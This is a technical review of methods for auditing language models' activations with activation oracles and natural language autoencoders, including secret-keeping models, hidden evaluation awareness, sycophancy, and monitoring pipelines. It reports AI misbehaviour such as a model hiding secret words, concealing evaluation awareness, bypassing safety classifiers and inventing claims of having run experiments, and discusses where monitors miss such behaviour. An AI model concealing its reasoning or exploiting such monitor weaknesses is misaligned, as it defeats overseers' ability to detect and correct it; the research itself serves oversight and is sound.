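On Qwen3.6-27B, recovering free text's errors accounts for the whole gain from forced choice. Free text was wrong on 77% of the samples, and forced choice got 39% of those right, or 30 percentage points. Adding the 23% that free text got right gives 53%, which matches the accuracy of forced choice. The same sum for Gemma-3-27B gives 61%, but forced choice reached only 55%, so it must have missed about one in seven of the words that free text got right. One possible reason is that a free answer can lead up to the word with a phrase, while forced choice makes the word the entire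 answer.

Forced choice also helped in the 44–64% of samples where none of the oracle's 20 answers contained the secret word. It still identified the word in 23–30% of those samples. A word that never appears in 20 answers probably has less than about a 14% chance of appearing in any one of them, so even differences in likelihood between unlikely answers can be evidence. An auditor scoring hypotheses relies on such differences, because the oracle would rarely write any of the hypotheses unprompted.

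Torrielli and colleagues used raw scores, with no PMI or null baseline, so if an oracle scores "gold" above "salt" whatever the activation contains, that bias remains in the results. Each word is the secret in exactly 5% of the samples, so its average forced-choice probability should also be 5%. Dividing each word's probability by its actual average, as in batch calibration, would remove a constant bias. They did not try this, so it is unclear how many of the wrong choices (35–47% of all choices) a baseline would fix.

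*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* instead takes the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and has an NLA describe it. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models, but they are again generated text, not scores.

### Agreement among sampled answers

An auditor without a list of candidates can't use forced choice. For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement was the most reliable measure of confidence. Agreement, like semantic entropy, adds together different wordings of the same answer, and grouping them is easy here because each answer reduces to one word.

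Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, and an oracle can repeat a mistake. How often it does so depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0.3, the oracles gave nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it was right, and the ECE was between 0.33 and 0.61. The best temperature was 1.0 for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. An agreement of 80% can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy, depending on the oracle and its settings.

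Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which the average agreement matches the accuracy on a few words with known answers. Five words were enough to bring the expected calibration error on the remaining words close to the lowest achievable. When no answers are known, they recommend a temperature of 1.0. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* uses agreement as a filter on the same kind of task. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. The filter therefore leaves correct answers for about 18% of all items and discards roughly three in five of the correct answers. This makes it useful for an auditor who wants to report a finding but poorly suited to ruling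 something out, because a missing answer is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Comparing one word with another

The averages hide large differences between words. These are some of the accuracies with sampled answers, in percent:

| Secret word | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 83 | 38 | 62 | 47 |
| blue | 18 | 50 | 16 | 56 |
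| rock | 12 | 17 | 9 | 59 |
| song | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

"Rock" is the hardest word for the Qwen3-8B oracle and the second easiest for the Gemma-3-27B oracle. A correction for how common each word is would be the same for every oracle, so it couldn't remove this difference. "Song" is hard for all four oracles, so its absence from an oracle's answers is very weak evidence that a model isn't hiding it. These figures come from free-text answers, and results may be more even with forced choice.

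The differences also affect recalibration. As noted earlier, a Platt calibrator for answer probability on Qwen3-8B worked much less well on new words than on new samples of the same words. The other oracles show how unpredictable this is. Each figure below is the ECE after Platt scaling:

| Oracle | Answer probability, same words | Answer probability, new words | Forced choice, same words | Forced choice, new words |
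|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the calibrator for answer probability transferred with no loss. On Gemma-2-9B, applying it raised the error on the new words from 0.07 to 0.10. The researchers divided the words into two groups of ten only once, so another division might give somewhat different numbers. Still, an auditor who calibrates an oracle on known hypotheses can't assume that the calibration holds for a new one, and should at least test it on hypotheses left out of the fit. Sentences about suspicion, deception and a user's age differ from one another far more than the twenty short, everyday words used here.

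Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found an even more direct problem with comparing words. They trained oracles on the activations of secret-keeping versions of Qwen3-8B. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become especially good at reading "leaf", but it became worse at exactly that word. With models trained only on the secret-word game and willing to give hints, an ordinary oracle recovered the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret managed 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. (The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.)

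They then made a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. In the experiments with one secret, a linear probe could usually still find the missing word in the oracle's internal activations, so the information was present but didn't reach the output. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training activation, because that concept doesn't help it choose between answers. If so, training an oracle on the model under audit could make the oracle miss whatever that model always represents.

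### What the list takes for granted

Forced choice suits the secret-word task almost perfectly. The list of twenty candidates always contains exactly one true word, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Each candidate is true equally often, so leaving out the prior does no harm. The candidates are all single words, so length and paraphrase hardly matter.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in an audit. Forced choice always returns a winner, even when every candidate is false. Suppose the oracle's 80% confidence is calibrated for lists that include the truth. If only half of an auditor's lists include it, and the oracle gives some candidate 80% just as often when the truth is missing, that candidate is right only 40% of the time. The secret-word experiments always include the true word among the candidates, so they don't show whether the confidence would fall as it should when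 the word is missing. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that the case with neither candidates nor labels is the most important for auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know it in advance.

A study of longer phrases, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), shows how much an incomplete list of candidates can hurt results. It used 2,400 fill-in sentences that each require an unstated idea, such as "black hole" when the answer is "event horizon". The method proposes candidate phrases, turns each into a vector and compares its direction with the activation. Like scoring by decoder likelihood, it needs a list of candidates. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list, it ranked in the top ten for 80–99% of the sentences, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method had to propose the phrase itself,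 this fell to 23–62%. The scoring worked well, and most failures occurred because the method didn't propose the right phrase.

### Questions about what a model is doing

Auditors also have questions that don't involve secret words, convenient as those are for testing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also introduced AObench, a set of eleven tasks meant to measure the abilities a good oracle should have without rewarding text inversion. In one task, the oracle gets activations from identical tokens that followed different contexts, and it should give different answers. In others, it must predict the numbers in a calculation, the answer a model would give if interrupted while reasoning, or whether the model is about to change course.

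An oracle trained with the original recipe scored 0.24 on a scale where chance is 0. The researchers raised this to 0.44, mainly by using better training questions. They also used training text written by the target model, activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection. The new questions are about what the model goes on to write, and a language model chose them to be hard to answer from the preceding text. The improved oracles still often hallucinate, and the researchers warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are noisy.

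In this work, the original oracle was no better than chance (50% accuracy) at judging whether a model was being sycophantic (telling a user what they want to hear). Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" whatever the activation contains. But the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the bias was mostly a constant shift, which a null baseline or a better threshold could correct. The researchers recommend AUROC for such questions, partly because rewording a question affects it less than it affects accuracy.

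The experiment most like the recurring example gave a much weaker result. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether an oracle can tell that a model thinks it is being evaluated. To get labels, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning while still adding the symbol. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions. When they wrote in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried. The label is imperfect because the model reacts much more to exam-like formats than to suspicious requests.

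The oracle had learned from the original model, so it didn't know what the symbol meant. Donnelly and colleagues asked it "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and took the difference between the scores of "evaluation" and "deployment". They tried 18 versions, varying the layer, the order of the two options and the start of the answer. The best version had a median AUROC of 0.63 over four datasets, using activations from just before the model began to reason:

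| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.70 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.56 |
| Triggers (further tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.52 |

Even these numbers are inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of the 18 versions by its results on the same four datasets. A copy of the model with no oracle training reached 0.58 when they picked its best version in the same way, so the training added little. On BBH, the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so an oracle could do well there by recovering the format of the prompt.

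The gap between 0.63 and the 0.92–0.96 for secret words partly reflects a difference in what the AUROC measures. For secret words, it measures whether confident answers are more often right, while here it measures whether a single hypothesis scores higher on activations where it is true. An auditor needs the latter to find the suspicious transcripts in a large collection. The task may also be hard for any method, since the best linear probe had a median of 0.66 and the best version of a method related to the logit lens had 0.72. The model may not have detected the test by that point. But the format was as favourable as in the secret-word task, with two one-word answers, one of which was always right. If scoring is this weak here, it is unlikely to do better with longer sentences.

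### Whole sentences

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses hypotheses closer to those an auditor would write. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it. The model then wrote eight false versions of the account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The accounts in each set have similar lengths and wordings, so the confounds are much smaller than they are between "This is a test." and "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation."

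A judge, which was also a language model, had to find the true account using some piece of evidence. Its score was the share of rivals that the true account beat, with 0.5 as chance. Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from the wrong conversation, as a null baseline. With mismatched transcripts, the judge still scored 0.60, because something in the wording of the true accounts gave them away. The study therefore reports a gain over this floor:

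$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The gain was 92–100% with the right transcript. With NLA descriptions of an activation, it was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. An activation oracle's answer gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. If the floor is 0.60, a gain of 19% is a score of only 0.68. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for telling which of several similar claims about it was true. One causal question was whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but little of it appeared in the text from any of the three methods.

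These results are discouraging for generated descriptions, but they don't show how well decoder scores would do. Denamganaï asked the oracle one general question and never showed it the accounts, so it may have left out the claim that mattered. Forced choice identified many secret words that the oracle didn't write, and scoring each account as the oracle's answer might similarly recover some of what its written answer omitted.

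A researcher could test this directly with the secret-word models by writing a hypothesis such as "The model is hiding the word moon" in several wordings for each of the twenty words, scoring every version with and without a baseline, and checking how often the ranking changes with the wording. Leaving the true word off the list in some samples would show whether the oracle's confidence falls when every hypothesis is false.

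## Scoring a hypothesis by how well it predicts the activation

A decoder score measures how probable a sentence is, given an activation. An auditor can also reverse the question and ask how probable the activation is, given the sentence:

$$L(s;h) = \log p(h \mid s)$$

This is a likelihood in the statistical sense. The auditor can estimate it with an NLA's reconstructor, which turns any text into a vector that can be compared with the activation. The score doesn't include the probability of the sentence, so it doesn't automatically penalize rare words or extra tokens. Each sentence has its own distribution over activations, so paraphrases don't have to share a fixed amount of probability, and two true claims can both fit well. If both scores came from a single coherent joint distribution, ranking sentences by $L$ would give the same order as ranking them by PMI, without the need to measure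 a baseline.

### From squared error to nats

As with the NLA's reward, the squared reconstruction error is a Gaussian log likelihood, up to scale and a constant, if the reconstructor's errors are independent and equally large in every coordinate. When two sentences compete on one activation, the constant cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(h \mid s_1)}{p(h \mid s_2)} = \frac{\lVert h - R(s_2)\rVert^2 - \lVert h - R(s_1)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

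The variance $\sigma^2$ determines how strong the evidence looks, but not which sentence ranks first. Suppose an activation has length 1 and 4,096 coordinates, and two sentences leave squared errors of 0.24 and 0.25 (invented values). If a typical squared error of 0.25 spreads evenly and independently over all the coordinates, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.25/4,096 and the better sentence leads by 82 nats, which is nearly conclusive. If the errors lie along only 50 independent directions, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25/50 and the lead is 1 nat. The squared errors are the same in both cases, so an auditor has to fit the scale on activations with known answers, as with decoder scores.

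The formula also gives every sentence the same $\sigma^2$. A vague hypothesis such as "The user is a person" should predict a wider spread of activations than a specific one, but a reconstructor that returns one vector per sentence can't represent the difference. Released NLAs compare only directions. Lek and colleagues note that the resulting score is also a log likelihood, up to scale and a constant, for a distribution on the sphere that depends only on its mean direction.

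Even with the right scale, the likelihood would be for a slightly different hypothesis. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's descriptions, so it estimates how probable the activation is given that the verbalizer wrote this text, which is proportional to $p(h)\,\pi(z \mid h)$. The auditor wants the probability given that the claim is true. The two agree only if the verbalizer's choice of words tracks the truth. The reconstructor also adapts to the verbalizer's current style. In one of Lek and colleagues' runs, its score over the first 200 updates improved by 38.8 units on the updated verbalizer's text but by only 5.7 on the initial verbalizer's text. An auditor's short hypothesis may differ even more from the text the reconstructor was trained on.

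### Better reconstruction and false claims

Training on reconstruction did not make NLA descriptions more accurate in two studies, which suggests that reconstruction is a poor test of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and had a language model split each description into claims and check them against the text before the activation. They skipped claims about upcoming text or hidden computation, which can't be checked this way. Their confabulation index averages the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects, both relative to the warm start. Over training, the index's correlation with the variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B.

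These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise during a training run will correlate, and half of the index measures bad writing. Late in training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was at most 11 percentage points above its starting value, so most of the problem was already there after the warm start. Still, the results show that reconstruction training does not remove false claims by itself.

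The absolute rates are high. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text failed to support or contradicted 76–93% of the claims:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The last column shows how often a judge that saw only the description picked out the text that came next. These rates show that the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activation, even though most of their checkable claims fail. In one case, the performer's real surname in the source was Grizzell, and the description gave Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. The wrong names resemble the right one, which may be enough to help a reconstructor.

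Further training can also remove true information that an auditor would want. Bazzani and Mossing checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible technique for a maths problem that Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately, and whether they revealed the period of a book. Both results improved early in training and then declined, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Rewarding true claims directly for a final 50 iterations made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague and hedged.

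### A true hypothesis that earns nothing

Scoring with a reconstructor that returns one vector can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that has four equally likely values: right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. Suppose the activation is "right" and the hypothesis is that it is horizontal. This true hypothesis rules out half of the possibilities and raises the probability of the actual value from 1/4 to 1/2, so its score should be $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

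Under squared error it earns nothing. If $\mu$ is the average of the values that remain possible, the lowest expected error for a guess of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

The four values average to zero, and so do left and right alone. The best achievable error is 2 with or without the hypothesis. Some audit hypotheses have this form. For example, "The model has made up its mind about whether this is a test" leaves open two conclusions that might point in opposite directions.

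Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. The copy is $x = ah + b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. In their example, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the copy lands at $a\,(0.55, 0.5)$, about equally close to "right" and "up". Without the hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%, and the other two directions share the rest. The best estimate is the average weighted by these probabilities, $(0.48, 0.41)$, which has a squared error of 0.44. The hypothesis excludes "up" and "down", which raises the probability of "right" to 96%, moves the estimate to $(0.91, 0)$, and reduces the error to 0.008.

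A single noise level would be a poor basis for a score. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation whatever the text says, and with almost nothing but noise, only the average matters again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \log p(h \mid z) \ge R(h,z) - c(h)$$

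Here $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ is the log of the signal-to-noise ratio, $x_\lambda$ is the copy at that level, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. The term $c(h)$ doesn't depend on the text, so it cancels when we compare two hypotheses on the same activation. With ideal estimates, the gain for the horizontal hypothesis is about 0.69 nats, which is the correct amount.

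The bound is a better basis for the reverse score than squared error because it can represent several separate possibilities and has a natural unit. But the difference between two lower bounds equals the log likelihood ratio only if both bounds are equally tight, and a trained reconstructor may be better on some sentences than on others. The term $c(h)$ also changes with the activation, so an auditor can't compare raw values of $R$ across activations.

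Lek and colleagues used the bound to train verbalizers, not to score auditors' hypotheses. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower than with ordinary training on all three models: 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus. Predictions from the descriptions were about as accurate as with ordinary training. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which is unsurprising, since the new reward also depends on how well a description predicts the activation and not on whether its claims are true.

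### Checking one claim at a time

An auditor usually cares about a single claim rather than a whole description. To test whether the reconstructor could check single claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy on individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

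Šekrst and Geld read the same result as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the truth, not to whether it is true. They argue that if it measured truth, related and unrelated false claims would score equally badly. This is a little too strict, since a false claim about the right dynasty still identifies the dynasty correctly. In practice, though, a false claim that is close to the truth can score almost as well as the truth, and an auditor's competing hypotheses are often that close to one another.

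They object more broadly that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. For example, a reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" equally.

Steering experiments answer part of this objection. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the NLA description to mouse-related ones. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the edit changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in the activation that affects the model's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the model's behaviour after steering confirmed the role of the activation,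 which the reconstruction score could not have done.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims more strictly by replacing each one with a false alternative instead of deleting it. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses many real effects, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the corrected share would still be under 8%. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score depends mainly on the general subject and hardly on the details.

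Some of this insensitivity comes from the activation itself. A probe recovered specific facts roughly one-third as well as it recovered the general subject, and no scoring method can confirm a detail that the activation doesn't contain. Much of a description may also be unnecessary for reconstruction. The researchers who started an NLA from deliberately false summaries also trained one on only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token. That NLA explained 67% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained on full summaries.

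### Hypotheses that the verbalizer did not write

Denamganaï ran the most direct test of the reverse score. The lineups of one true account and eight altered versions, described earlier, went to the reconstructor as well as to a language-model judge. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector had the highest cosine with the activation won:

$$\text{score}(s) = \cos\bigl(R(s),\,h\bigr)$$

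Denamganaï reports that the reconstructor's gain over the floor was 58–74% for Qwen2.5-7B on the easier task, where the competing accounts described other conversations. When the rivals were close, so that one account might mention a trademark and another a copyright, the gain fell to about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma-3-12B. When a paraphrase replaced the true account and the rivals stayed the same, no significant gain remained.

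The paraphrase result shows that an auditor can't escape the effects of wording by using the reverse score. Although this score has no term for a sentence's own probability, rewording a true account cancelled the advantage it had from being true. This is compatible with the finding that paraphrasing an NLA description barely affects the variance explained, because a change that is small relative to the whole activation can still be larger than the difference between "trademark" and "copyright".

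The reconstructor might also attach meanings to words that no outside reader shares. Suppose the verbalizer writes "copyright" whenever the activation is about trademarks and "trademark" whenever it is about copyright, and the reconstructor undoes the swap. The reconstructions are as good as before, but the descriptions mislead anyone who reads them. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling of texts leaves all reconstruction scores unchanged, so no such score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. An auditor who uses this reconstructor to score a written hypothesis has the same problem, because when the activation is about trademarks, the false hypothesis that it is about copyright would score best.

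Dingeto found such private codes in a small artificial setting, where template stories made every fact in the activations known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. With a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The evidence for private codes is weaker in real models. Denamganaï found that Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's on Qwen's descriptions, but did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions. Private codes therefore don't explain the poor results against close rivals, though an auditor should still repeat a score with an independent reconstructor where one exists.

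### Concept Lens

A different way to obtain a vector for a hypothesis is to let the target model read it. Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues tested on unstated ideas such as "black hole", inserts each candidate phrase $C$ into a fixed prompt. The prompt asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The model's activations on the sentence about Paris still contain traces of the concept. Subtracting the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position $t$ and taking a weighted average leaves a vector for the phrase:

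$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are the same for every phrase. The method then maps this vector and the activation under study through a linear estimate of their effect on the model's final layer. It scores the phrase by how closely the two resulting directions align. A language model's probabilities help propose the candidates but do not affect their scores.

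This removes most of the effect of token count. Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words into two tokens each ("airport" into "air" and "port", for example), and the resulting vector matched the original word's direction better than any of the other 499 in 98–99.8% of cases. The scores also depend on the activation. When they kept the candidates fixed but swapped in the activation from a paired sentence about another concept, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 61–87% to 1–10%. Many decoder scores have never been tested against this kind of matched-prompt baseline.

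Concept Lens is much better at scoring a phrase on its list than at finding the right phrase to include. Its success rates for both are somewhat generous, because a target counted as a success if it reached the top ten at any layer within a middle range.

Gong and colleagues also compared Concept Lens with ordinary likelihood, measured as the average log probability per token of each phrase as a continuation of the prompt. They used lists that already contained the target. Concept Lens put more targets in the top ten on all five models, but its lead varied from 98% against 71% on Llama-3.1-8B to 90% against 88% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Qwen3-14B, likelihood ranked the target first more often (33% against 20%). Concept Lens again had the advantage of using its best layer for each target, while likelihood had only one value. The likelihood also came from the text alone, so the test doesn't show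 that Concept Lens would beat an activation oracle's score.

Most of the evidence is about short phrases, but a few examples are closer to what an auditor would ask. The candidate "humour or irony" ranked 3rd among the candidates and vocabulary tokens when a speaker used a phrase sarcastically, and 4,930th when the speaker used it sincerely. A full hypothesis would be harder to score. "The model suspects a test" and "The model does not suspect a test" would both activate the target model's representation of tests, so their vectors might be nearly the same. Gong and colleagues did not test such pairs.

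### Old and new confounds

Predicting the activation removes the arithmetic that made wording so troublesome for decoder scores, but wording comes back through the vector that each sentence produces:

| Property of the hypothesis | Effect on a decoder score | Effect on a reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Every token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. | There is no fixed penalty, but each added detail moves the vector. |
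| Rare words | They lower the score. | There is no fixed penalty, but the reconstructor may handle unfamiliar words badly. |
| Many paraphrases | They divide the claim's probability. | They don't compete, but each one gives a somewhat different vector. |
| Other true claims | They take probability away. | They don't compete, but the claim about the main topic fits best. |
| Small false details | The decoder may find them improbable. | They may have almost no effect. |

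This score's bias toward the main topic matters most in an audit. Suppose we measure the squared error each text leaves on the activation from the recurring example, with these invented results: 0.80 for a meaningless text, 0.78 for "This is a test.", 0.77 for "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." and 0.60 for "The user wants help with code." The two sentences about a test now score almost equally, as they should. The sentence about code has a much lower error because most of the activation is about code, but that lower error is not evidence against the assistant suspecting a test.

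A fairer comparison holds the main topic fixed. The auditor could score "The user wants help with code, and the assistant suspects a test" against "The user wants help with code, and the assistant suspects nothing." If these leave errors of 0.585 and 0.590, the difference at least concerns whether the assistant suspects a test. But Dingeto rarely found this kind of difference to be measurable, and Denamganaï saw it disappear under paraphrase, so the auditor should score several paraphrases of each version. If the errors vary by 0.02 among paraphrases of the same claim, a gap of 0.005 between the two claims is not evidence for either.

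Choosing the best-scoring paraphrase would make the problem worse. When Dingeto let an adversary replace a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the highest reconstruction score, the penalty for the false word was about 87% smaller than usual. An auditor who looks for the wording that best fits the activation is running the same search, and can end up with a false hypothesis that scores nearly as well as a true one.

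## What the scores can support in safety monitoring

How much a misleading score matters depends on how a safety team uses it. The team can use scores to decide which transcripts people read first, to compare two models or two versions of a test, or to trigger an automatic action, such as blocking an output.

| Use | What the scores need | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cases for human review | Discrimination | Reviewers waste time on false cases or never reach a true one. |
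| Comparing conditions or model versions | A scale that stays the same | The team sees a change that didn't happen, or misses one that did. |
| Automatic flags and release decisions | Calibrated probabilities and known error rates | The system blocks harmless work or lets harm through, and nobody checks. |

If every score from a decoder is 4 nats too high, the order of the cases is still correct, and so is the difference between two conditions. But an automatic threshold meant to flag likelihood ratios above 100 would flag every case with a true ratio above about 2.

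### Rare behaviour and base rates

Auditors often look for very rare behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring detected the model getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains some behaviour, and that a score has a correctly calibrated likelihood ratio of 100. The posterior odds are

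$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 100 \approx \frac{1}{100}$$

so the probability is still only about 1%. A million transcripts would include 100 true cases. A threshold that catches 80% of them and has a false alarm rate of 0.8% also has a ratio of 100, and it would produce 80 correct flags and about 8,000 false ones.

A posterior of 50% would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If a method's ratios are calibrated, ratios this high occur in at most 1 in 10,000 activations without the property. To confirm this with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to test about 30,000 independent activations without the property and find no ratio that high.

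Whether a 1% probability justifies acting depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs $F$ and a miss costs $M$, acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold for review is about 0.1%, so a 1% posterior easily justifies reading the transcript. The threshold for blocking an output is 50% if blocking a harmless one is as bad as letting a harmful one through. Torrielli and colleagues warn that uncalibrated scores put the threshold in the wrong place, so a monitoring system acts on confident errors or discards useful answers.

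A release decision also requires the monitor's miss rate. If a monitor that never misses finds no cases in 3,000 transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. If the monitor catches only a third of cases, that limit rises to 0.3%, and if the miss rate is unknown, the result sets no limit.

### Ordering cases for review

For human review, the scores only need to rank enough of the true cases near the top. Suppose true cases are rare, the scores of true and false cases are normally distributed with the same spread, and people read the top 1% of transcripts. An AUROC of 0.63, Donnelly and colleagues' best result for evaluation awareness, would put about 3% of the true cases in that top 1%. An AUROC of 0.83, the figure for sycophancy in the work on better oracles, would put about 16% there. Both beat the 1% that random reading would find, but reviewers who stopped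 there would still miss most true cases.

The scores also have to add something to an ordinary monitor that reads the transcript. Denamganaï proves that when the transcript settles whether a claim is true, the activation can't contain more information about the claim than the transcript does. For such claims, a team's effort is better spent on reading the transcript. A decoder can add the most when the transcript leaves the question open, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

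For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an NLA later in the review, on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Most came from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator with access to the NLA read the transcripts, Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one case, the model had no tools for running code but wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA descriptions at those tokens included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the statement was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented it as made up, which a reviewer can weigh against the possibility of a careless mistake.

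Flagging transcripts first also raises the base rate. If 1 in 10 flagged transcripts contains the behaviour, a likelihood ratio of 100 gives a probability of 92%. But the ratio has to be measured on flagged transcripts, where the false cases look more like the true ones. A ratio measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too high. The card's description of this pipeline doesn't include false-alarm or miss rates. This omission matters less when people check the findings than it would if the findings triggered automatic blocks.

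### Many tokens and many hypotheses

An auditor who scores a sentence at many tokens has many chances of a false alarm. Suppose that each token has a 1% false alarm rate, that the tokens are independent, and that a transcript counts as flagged if any of 50 tokens exceeds the threshold. The false alarm rate per transcript is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

To reduce the share of transcripts with a false alarm from 39% to 1%, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.02% per token. These figures assume that tokens are independent. Real tokens from one transcript aren't, and if false alarms cluster in a few transcripts, they would affect fewer than 39% of them. The auditor therefore has to measure the error rate on whole transcripts, using the same rule as in the audit.

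Requiring several tokens to agree makes a flag stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in NLA descriptions were more likely to be true if they recurred at several token positions. As an invented example, suppose that suspicion of a test raises the chance that a token exceeds the threshold from 1% to 3%:

| Rule | Flagged without suspicion | Flagged with suspicion | Likelihood ratio |
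|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 50 tokens | 39% | 78% | 2 |
| At least 3 of 50 tokens | 1.4% | 19% | 14 |

The second rule misses about four in five suspicious transcripts, so it is better for limiting false flags than for ruling out suspicion. The gain is also smaller if the same false reading tends to repeat across neighbouring tokens.

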